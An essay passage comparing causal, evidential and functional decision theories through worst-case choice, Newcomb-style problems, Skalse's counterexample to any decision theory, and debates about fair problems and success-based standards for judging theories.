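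The reply is that someone who can't choose between two models should also consider mixtures of them. With a credence of one half in each model, A and B are each worth $5 and C is worth $6, so C is best. Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets always include such mixtures. Hansen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a robust rule is also the best rule for an ordinary agent who believes a single, suitably pessimistic model.

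If C pays only $4, adding mixtures isn't enough, because at every credence either A or B is worth at least $5. An agent who compares the three options by their worst cases will still choose C, since A and B might pay nothing. She can do better by tossing a coin to choose between A and B, which guarantees an average of $5. So the reply works only if she can randomise and the speaker doesn't choose whether to lie after seeing the coin.

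A version of the objection still holds. The pessimistic model that justifies her choice can change with the options on offer, so no single belief explains everything she does. Suppose A and B each pay $1 more than before, and she must choose between the improved A and the plain coin toss. She takes the toss, because its lowest average is $5 and the improved A might pay only $1. For the same reason, she prefers the toss to the improved B. Now suppose she will face one of these two choices, with equal probability. If she takes the toss whichever choice she faces, she averages $5, but taking the improved option would average $6, whether or not the speaker is lying.

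She can avoid this loss by choosing a whole policy in advance, since the policy of taking the sweetened options guarantees her more. The infra-Bayesian update is designed to keep her to such a policy. But she has to know beforehand which choices she might face, and her beliefs about that can also be false.

### Errors that experience doesn't correct

An agent cannot always rely on learning from her mistakes instead of being cautious, because a false belief can keep her from seeing the evidence against it. Someone who believes that B is worthless never tries it. If A pays $6 every day, as she expects, she can keep taking A for the rest of her life, even though B would have paid $10.

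Caution can have the same effect. Suppose the agent who takes C sees only what C pays. She learns nothing about the speaker, so her range stays at 0.3 to 1 and she takes C again. Aryal and colleagues describe an agent like this. It chooses between two arms that each pay 1 with some probability, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. An unknown mechanism resets the probabilities each round. The agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, however often the first arm does better. They defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive until the agent chose it.

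When the situation is more stable, experimenting can be the cautious plan. In the earlier ten-round game, where the speaker either always lied or always told the truth, an agent who tried A and learned from the result won at least $90, compared with $60 for taking C every time. A worst-case chooser will therefore try A if she compares whole plans, but not if she considers each round separately.

Experiments don't help if the agent has no hypothesis that fits what she sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe a state in which such learning can end, where each agent does what is best given her belief, and her belief fits the evidence at least as well as any other she considers possible. Her actions affect which evidence she gets, so a false belief and the behaviour it leads to can sustain each other.

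For example, suppose a CDT agent plays Newcomb's problem every day against the 99% accurate predictor and always learns what was in box B. She assumes that B is full with some fixed probability, whatever she is disposed to do. Since she always takes both boxes, B is full 1% of the time. She estimates the probability at 1%, which fits her evidence perfectly, and keeps taking both boxes.

Now suppose she experiments by taking one box on a tenth of the days, and the predictor foresees those days as accurately as the others. B is full on 99% of the days when she takes one box and on 1% of the rest, or 10.8% of all days. The pattern is plain, but her model has no place for it. The best she can do is to raise her estimate to 10.8%, and she still prefers both boxes. (A causal theorist would say that she could notice the pattern and rightly go on taking both.)

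Learning is more reliable when the agent hasn't ruled out the truth. Hansen and colleagues cite work by Araujo and Sandroni, who found that people's beliefs eventually come to match the process that generates their evidence if, roughly, they started by giving some probability to whatever that process might produce in the long run. This may take too long to help someone who has to choose now.

### Cautious CDT and cautious FDT

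Worst-case choice still needs a decision theory. The agent uses CDT, EDT or FDT to value each act under each of her models, then takes the act whose lowest value is highest. The table applies this method to some earlier problems, for a CDT agent who is sure she isn't a simulated copy.

| Problem | Models she considers | Cautious CDT agent | Cautious FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | The report is 30% to 100% reliable | Takes C | Takes C |
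| Newcomb's problem | A 99% accurate simulation, or a coin toss | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem | A 99% accurate simulation, or a gene test that she has almost certainly failed | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
| Bomb in view | A nearly perfect predictor, or a man who plants bombs for everybody | Takes Right | Takes Right |
| Driver in the desert | A staged stranding, or an accident | Refuses to pay | Pays |

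Choosing cautiously doesn't settle the dispute between the theories, because the CDT agent takes both boxes under every model of the predictor, however many she considers.

Choosing an option that is safe under several models helps the FDT agent in Bomb, where an ordinary FDT agent who trusted a fraudulent predictor would burn to death. But she pays $100 almost every time she meets a genuine predictor, because he foresees that she will take Right.

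The gene test shows that choosing the option with the best worst case can go badly wrong. Suppose that, if the predictor reads genes, B is full with a probability of only 1%. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If he simulates her, they are worth $990,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing has the higher minimum, so she takes both boxes. This gains her $1,000 if he reads genes, in which case she is likely to get little anyway, but loses her $979,000 if he simulates her. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimising the largest possible regret instead. That rule recommends one-boxing here, because its largest regret is $1,000, compared with $979,000 for two-boxing.

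In the desert, the cautious FDT agent compares losing $200,000 with losing her life, so she pays every driver. She would pay even if there were 99 staged strandings for each accident, although refusing would then be the better policy. Predictor Alpha can exploit her without convincing her that her stranding was an accident, as long as she can't rule it out.

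## How to compare decision theories fairly

Each of the three theories does worse than a rival in some problem. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, CDT agents average $979,000 less than one-boxers. In XOR Blackmail, EDT agents pay a blackmailer who sends them a letter about termites. In Newcomb's Revenge, FDT agents get $1,000 while CDT agents get $1,001,000. To rank the theories, one has to decide which problems count and how much. People can also disagree about who did better given the same payoffs.

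Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can beat all its rivals in every setting. They imagine a rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly in most situations, but its followers would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. Nobody would adopt the rule because of that case. A fair comparison has to leave out problems like this one, but it can't leave out a problem just because one's favourite theory does badly in it.

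### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They say they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, though they admit nobody has yet defined fairness precisely. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box. A mind reader who punished an agent for following CDT would be treating her unfairly.

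*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* turns a similar standard into four conditions:

- The agent gets to make decisions.
- Predictors can simulate her perfectly.
- She knows in advance everything about her situation, including which simulations she might be in.
- Predictors can find out what she does, but not which decision theory she follows.

The third condition rules out Revenge, and the fourth rules out payments for holding a theory. The post imagines two beings who make such payments, one giving $1,000,000 to everyone who follows CDT and the other giving it to everyone who follows FDT.

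Bentham's Bulldog notes that people can be rewarded or punished in real life for the decision theory they hold. He says that if you adopt FDT, academic philosophers will think you silly, which will make you sad, and that he would lose the fun of arguing with FDT's defenders if he adopted it. A reply on LessWrong answers that someone could punish the followers of any theory, so these examples are not evidence against FDT in particular. But Bentham's Bulldog's main complaint is that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also rewards people according to how they respond to a decision problem.

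A CDT agent can win the million in Newcomb's problem if she has her own reason to take one box. For instance, she might wrongly believe that touching the thousand opens a trapdoor under the million, and the predictor would foresee that she leaves the thousand behind. But if the reward were for following FDT, she could not get it whatever she chose.

A more serious weakness of the definition is that "depends" is ambiguous. Suppose a predictor fills box B for people without the two-boxing gene. The payoff depends on the choice in the sense that one is evidence of the other, and by that measure EDT agents win. But the payoff doesn't depend on the choice in the sense that matters to FDT's defenders, and two-boxing is better. Schwarz raises this objection and adds that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent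 can't control. He can vaguely see a reading of the definition on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* likewise argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor punishes whoever picks the most useful option. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, answers that the predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, whether or not that is irrational. If the trapdoor were real, one-boxing would plainly be the most useful act, and he would still reward it.

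The four conditions list what predictors may do, which avoids the word "depends", but they don't settle how to score the agents. A causal theorist can accept all four and still hold that the two-boxer, who found box B empty, gave up nothing by taking both boxes.

### A daughter's choice and her father's

Schwarz's case Procreation tests the claim that FDT agents never lose in fair problems. A woman is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her life miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist, and she would rather exist in misery than not at all.

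Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to her, a miserable life with children 8, and never having existed 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended against children, there would be a 50% chance that she had never been born. Under FDT, having children is worth 8 and not having them is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she has them. A CDT agent in her place reasons that she already exists, stays childless and gets 10.

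Some of Schwarz's readers replied that the situation is impossible. If the father's choice made him miserable, he needed a reason for it, and the only one available is that his own father faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that he had said only that the woman has reason to believe her father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle the case without any paradox. Still, the chain has to begin with an ancestor whose own father faced no such choice. If that ancestor wrongly believed that his father had faced it, everyone after him could be right in believing the same about their own fathers. The case therefore needs someone to have a false belief, as the deceived copy does in Revenge, but that person need not be the agent.

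Another reader objected that the payoffs change with the theory. He said that a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, whereas an FDT agent chooses between no life and a bad one. Whether he is right depends on what sort of father the CDT agent had, which the problem doesn't specify.

| | FDT daughter | CDT daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Every father follows FDT | 8 | 10 |
| Each father follows his daughter's theory, counting only daughters who exist | 8 | 10 |
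| Each father follows his daughter's theory, counting the unborn as 0 | 8 | 5 |

In the first row, the CDT daughter benefits from having a father who followed FDT. In the last row, half the CDT daughters are never born, because their fathers also followed CDT. Schwarz wrote that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The last row provides one, but only if people who never existed count as having done worse.

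### A problem that defeats any theory

In the first row, people are rewarded or punished for what FDT recommends, whether or not they follow it. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) uses this feature to construct a counterexample to any decision theory.

The problem Skalse calls DP(XDT) is built around a given decision theory, XDT. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes worked out what XDT recommends in this very situation, then left the opaque box empty if XDT permits taking it and put $2,000 in it otherwise. The agent knows all this.

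| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of XDT gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, the rival theory reverses what XDT recommends. In the third, a follower of XDT who happens to take the transparent box does as well as anyone, but XDT would also have allowed her to leave with nothing. A defender could add an instruction to XDT for this one problem, but the result would be a new theory, and someone can construct the same kind of problem for it. If the theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the problem can depend on the prior too.

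An FDT agent in DP(FDT) reasons that if her procedure returned "opaque", the opaque box would be empty, so she takes the transparent box and gets $1,000, even though she knows the opaque box contains $2,000. A CDT agent in the same problem also knows this and takes the $2,000. Neither agent has been deceived. A CDT agent in DP(CDT) has trouble finding a stable answer. If she concludes that CDT recommends the transparent box, the opaque box must be full, and she would rather have it. If she concludes that CDT permits the opaque box, it must be empty, and she would rather have the transparent one. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option.

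DP(FDT) is hard to dismiss as unfair. Someone can set it up without knowing which theory the agent follows, and what the agent gets depends only on which box she takes. Everyone who faces the problem finds the same boxes with the same contents, so it also avoids the usual complaint against Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers get rich because the predictor gave them better options. Setting it up only requires computing what FDT recommends, which FDT's followers must be able to do anyway, rather than predicting what a person will do.

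In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. They find this intuitively unfair to the FDT agent. They suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent in a matching game where people are punished for acting like a CDT agent, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in a principled way.

The substitution works well for Skalse's problem. No agent can get more than $1,000 in the problem built against its own theory, because the opaque box is empty if that theory permits taking it. FDT ties for first place on this comparison, since FDT agents get this maximum in DP(FDT). EDT agents also get it in DP(EDT) if they know which theory they follow.

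A decision theory ought to be able to handle an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma against a stranger known to follow CDT. The simpler remedy of banning problems whose payoffs depend on what a named theory recommends would exclude this case, so it is too broad.

Skalse considers two other responses. One is to deny that the two agents face the same problem. They have the same boxes and see the same things, but an agent who knows that she follows XDT assigns different probabilities from the other agent to what is in the opaque box, given each choice she might make. If a fair comparison requires agents with identical beliefs, DP(XDT) is no longer a case in which one theory beats another. But this requirement would also rule out many versions of Newcomb's problem, because an EDT agent who knows her own theory can infer that she will take one box and that the opaque box is full, while a CDT agent can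 infer that hers is empty.

The other defense of XDT is that it gives the right answer even though it earns less. It seems true that if XDT recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing, so $1,000 is the most it can get them. But the rival who takes the $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either, so the right choice in a given situation would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse doubts that anyone can explain this without returning to the claim that the two agents face different problems.

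The recipe also produces a counterexample to a claim that one reader made to Schwarz. The reader compared decision problems to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. One program takes a problem and returns a strategy, and another scores the strategy. A theory passes if no other strategy would have scored higher. The reader claimed that FDT passes every such test and other theories don't. DP(FDT) fits his description, but FDT fails it, because "transparent" scores $1,000 and "opaque" scores $2,000. Schwarz replied that FDT is still a sketch, whereas CDT and EDT have precise formulations, and that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. In his view, FDT fails every case in his post.

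### Giving every problem a weight

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes counting every problem, rather than excluding the unfair ones, and multiplying each result by how likely the problem is. It then argues that the unfair problems cancel out. Revenge and Newcomb's Apology together pay an FDT agent $1,002,000 and a CDT agent the same amount. A reward for following CDT and an equal reward for following FDT also cancel. If the two problems in each pair are equally likely, only Newcomb's problem separates the theories, and there the FDT agent gets $999,000 more.

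Write w for a problem's weight. The FDT agent's average lead, in dollars, is

999,000 · w(Newcomb) + 1,000,000 · [w(Apology) − w(Revenge)] + 1,000,000 · [w(reward for FDT) − w(reward for CDT)].

Equal weights make both brackets zero. But when the trick problems are common, even a slight imbalance between them matters more than Newcomb's problem does.

| Newcomb | Revenge | Apology | FDT agent averages | CDT agent averages |
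|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | $667,333 | $334,333 |
| 2% | 49% | 49% | $510,980 | $491,000 |
| 2% | 51% | 47% | $490,980 | $511,000 |

These figures assume that the copies never learn about the other problems. If every copy knew the weights, an FDT agent would average at least as much over these three problems as someone who always takes both boxes. The weights therefore affect the ranking of the two theories here only because some copies are mistaken about them.

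The post argues that Revenge and Apology should be equally likely because they are mirror images. But two problems can be described as mirror images without happening equally often. Treating them alike is still reasonable, because both involve giving away a great deal of money and nobody has an obvious motive to run either.

Assuming that a deception and its mirror image are equally likely is less reasonable when the deception is profitable. A driver who strands people so that he can charge for rescuing them makes money from FDT agents, but someone who secretly arranged for people to profit from their willingness to pay would make no money from it. People also have incentives to act in ways that disadvantage CDT and EDT agents. Blackmailers profit from these agents, who pay once a threat is in place, and an employer who can tell who will slack off has good reason to reward reliable people.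 The social rewards for holding a theory also favor different theories in a philosophy department and in the online community where FDT is popular.

The weights may also depend on which theory people follow. Deceivers have little reason to study FDT while few people follow it. If it became common, tricks aimed at its followers would become more profitable, and a theory that scored best when it was rare might stop doing so. An agent who wants to use a weighted score therefore needs to know who is trying to exploit whom, which she can't learn from a symmetry in the payoff tables.

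### Three experiments on Newcomb's problem

Under Greene's success-first approach, decision theorists should judge a theory by its results, as scientists judge a treatment, rather than by the appeal of its axioms. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they say the same. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so its advice is to pick at random, which works half the time. Most people say heads, and they do better. If four in five say heads, for instance, two strangers match 68% of the time.

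To test a theory, Greene describes what the agent believes, imagines a situation in which those beliefs match the objective chances, and works out the average results of following the theory. He ignores limits on the agent's ability to calculate. He also requires that the rewards can be specified without mentioning the theory she uses, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu treatment would not make it a worse treatment.

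The experiment's result depends on what the experimenter varies. The table shows which decision theory wins in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. In the version with transparent boxes, the predictor forecasts what the agent will do when she sees what the boxes contain.

| What varies | Opaque box B | Transparent box B |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the contents held fixed | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
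| The act, with everything that it is evidence about left free | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| The theory, adopted before the prediction | One-boxing, by $979,000 | One-boxing, by $979,000 |

The rows match the recommendations of CDT, EDT and FDT, and Greene favours the last. He finds it odd to think that being more rational could make an agent do worse than another with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck.

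Greene's method also answers Bentham's Bulldog's claim that EDT agents do better in the smoking lesion case because they smoke less and so are healthier on average. In Greene's experiment, a process unrelated to the agents' decision theories gives a certain share of people the lesion. Making someone an EDT agent then deprives her of the pleasure of smoking without changing her risk of cancer.

Bentham's Bulldog makes a better objection, that each theory does best by its own measure. FDT's defenders can say that it brings the most utility that follows from one's decision procedure, CDT's that it brings the most utility causally, and EDT's that it brings the most evidentially. Schwarz adds that someone already facing a blackmailer does far better under CDT. He thinks the more adequate test is how well agents do in a wide range of problems, however they came to face them. By that test, he argues,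 selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* extends this complaint by listing eight things that "better decision theory" could mean. We could ask which choice does better if a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. Two-boxing does, because no predictor could have foreseen the miracle. We could instead ask which actual people end up rich, and the answer is one-boxers. Or we could ask which programmers produce the most successful agents. The post argues that once someone specifies exactly which question they are asking, nothing remains to debate, and there is no deeper fact about which theory is best.

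One commenter was more hopeful and compared decision theory to chemistry. Before modern chemistry, people had several ways of thinking about materials, each useful for some purpose, and it might have seemed that none was best. Then chemists found concepts that worked far better than any of these. Another commenter replied that the comparison suits people who want to build useful agents, but that much of the debate seems to be about some independent fact of rationality.

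The charge succeeds against anyone who treats success as a neutral standard. It is weaker against Greene, who says what he varies and why. His problem is that a causal theorist can find it equally odd to call someone rational for turning down $1,000 that she could have taken at no cost.

Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents keep to plans they made earlier, but this doesn't help an agent who first hears of the predictor when he offers her the boxes. Christopher Meacham proposed that agents act as they would have committed themselves to act before they had any evidence. On a causal reading of his theory, the agent must judge, without evidence, how probable it is that the prediction is still in the future. If that probability is below about one in a thousand, she takes both boxes. Greene calls such probabilities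 vague or impossible to specify.

### Can performance settle the matter?

Clifton and DiGiovanni, two AI safety researchers, argue in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that "winning" gives very little guidance about how to form beliefs or make decisions. They consider four possible meanings of the word.

It could mean never choosing a plan that is certain to leave the agent worse off than another available plan would. Several well-known theorems show that anyone who avoids such plans behaves as if she had some prior and maximised expected utility. The theorems don't specify the prior or require her to reason in that way. An agent who works with a range of probabilities can also avoid sure losses if she chooses her plans carefully.

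Winning could also mean doing well in the long run, by trying different methods and keeping whichever works. This requires the agent to see the results she cares about and to have many chances, which she doesn't have if her first serious mistake is permanent.

A third possibility is to trust whichever method has worked so far. A good record justifies confidence only if whatever produced it is still operating, and relying on the record alone to establish that would be circular. In a footnote, the post links this to the no-free-lunch theorems. A method's future results depend on which problems come next, however well it has done so far.

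Finally, people sometimes say a theory wins when it recommends what already seemed right to them. For instance, many feel strongly that nobody should pay in response to the letter about termites. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that this is an intuition about a case, not a measurement.

They conclude that people also need principles that they accept for their own sake, such as giving more credence to simpler hypotheses. The attempt to weight problems supports this conclusion. Treating Revenge and Apology alike relies on the principle that two possibilities should get equal weight when nothing favours either, which could not have come from any record of past winnings.

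A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* resisted this sort of conclusion. He said nearly everyone agrees on which outcomes are better, such as having more money or not dying in a desert, and he was confused that people who don't want to die there would defend the algorithm that kills them. Someone replied by asking whether he meant the outcome of one decision or of following an algorithm generally. How the algorithms compare depends on which of these is meant.

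Still, Clifton and DiGiovanni's argument shows only that performance isn't enough by itself to rank decision theories. Once two people agree on the weights and on what to vary, a calculation can show that one of them is wrong. For instance, someone who thinks most advice is honest can't rank always doing the opposite of what CDT recommends above CDT itself, whatever she thinks of Newcomb's problem.

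### The act and the agent

The dispute might also come from confusing two questions. Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories are about which choice is rational, not about which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. He grants that it is better to be someone a blackmailer expects to refuse, but he thinks that once the threat has arrived, the rational choice is to pay.

A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly argues that CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation, while FDT is about which algorithm is most rational across all situations. He thinks Newcomb's problem looks like a paradox because a rational algorithm takes an irrational action, but that there is no contradiction, since "rational" describes the algorithm in one case and the action in the other. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country may be safer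 if it is ready to retaliate, even though retaliating would gain it nothing.

This removes much of the disagreement about transparent boxes. Both sides can accept that taking the thousand as well always gains $1,000, and that people who would leave it end up richer. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call the choice that gains $1,000 "rational" or the disposition that makes people richer.

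But CDT and EDT also disagree when the box is opaque, and both are theories about acts. An agent who asks only about the act still has to decide whether to hold the contents of the box fixed or treat her choice as evidence about them.

The distinction between the rational act and the best disposition also doesn't help someone facing the bomb. If she hears that Right is the rational act and that Left belongs to the best disposition, she still has to choose a box. Bentham's Bulldog tells her to ask about the act. FDT's defenders think she should do what the best disposition requires, and he is right that they need to argue for this. Another commenter doubts that people can choose their dispositions. Someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow will have to decide again tomorrow, and can treat the earlier resolution as advice from a former self.

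Schwarz notes that the second question makes most sense for someone who builds agents, and he imagines an engineer who wants her creation to gain as much as possible over its lifetime. But CDT and FDT still disagree about what she should build. Suppose she finishes a robot on Tuesday and it will meet two predictors. One will examine it on Wednesday. The other simulated it on Monday from her plans and has already filled or emptied his box. If she follows CDT, she makes the robot take one box from the first predictor, because this causes him to fill it, and two from the second, because she can no longer affect what he did. If she follows FDT and the Monday simulation ran the robot's procedure, she makes it take one box from both. Greene would say that the Monday prediction tests whatever produced the robot rather than the robot's own decision theory.

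Unlike the agent, a builder can allow for the agent's mistakes without knowing which of its beliefs are mistaken. Greene thinks it absurd to demand that an ideal theory perform well when beliefs are false, and compares this to expecting a flu treatment to cure people who only think they have the flu. But a doctor who often misdiagnoses flu has to consider how the treatment affects healthy patients. Greene also describes a non-ideal kind of experiment, which tests theories under an agent's actual limitations, such as too little time to calculate. False beliefs can be included among those limitations.

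Suppose an agent will meet some genuine Newcomb predictors, who simulate it with 99% accuracy, and some frauds, who plant a bomb for everybody. The agent will mistake the frauds for nearly perfect predictors. An FDT agent will do $979,000 better on average than a CDT agent with each genuine predictor. If the agent's survival is worth $10 million, the FDT agent will do $9,999,900 worse with each fraud. The agent's builder should therefore prefer CDT to FDT if there will be more than about one fraud for every ten genuine predictors.

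In this small world, though, she should choose EDT over the other two theories. An EDT agent takes one box from the genuine predictors and pays $100 to avoid a visible bomb, so it matches the better of the other two every time. FDT would do as well as EDT only if she expected almost ten thousand letters about termites for each fraud.
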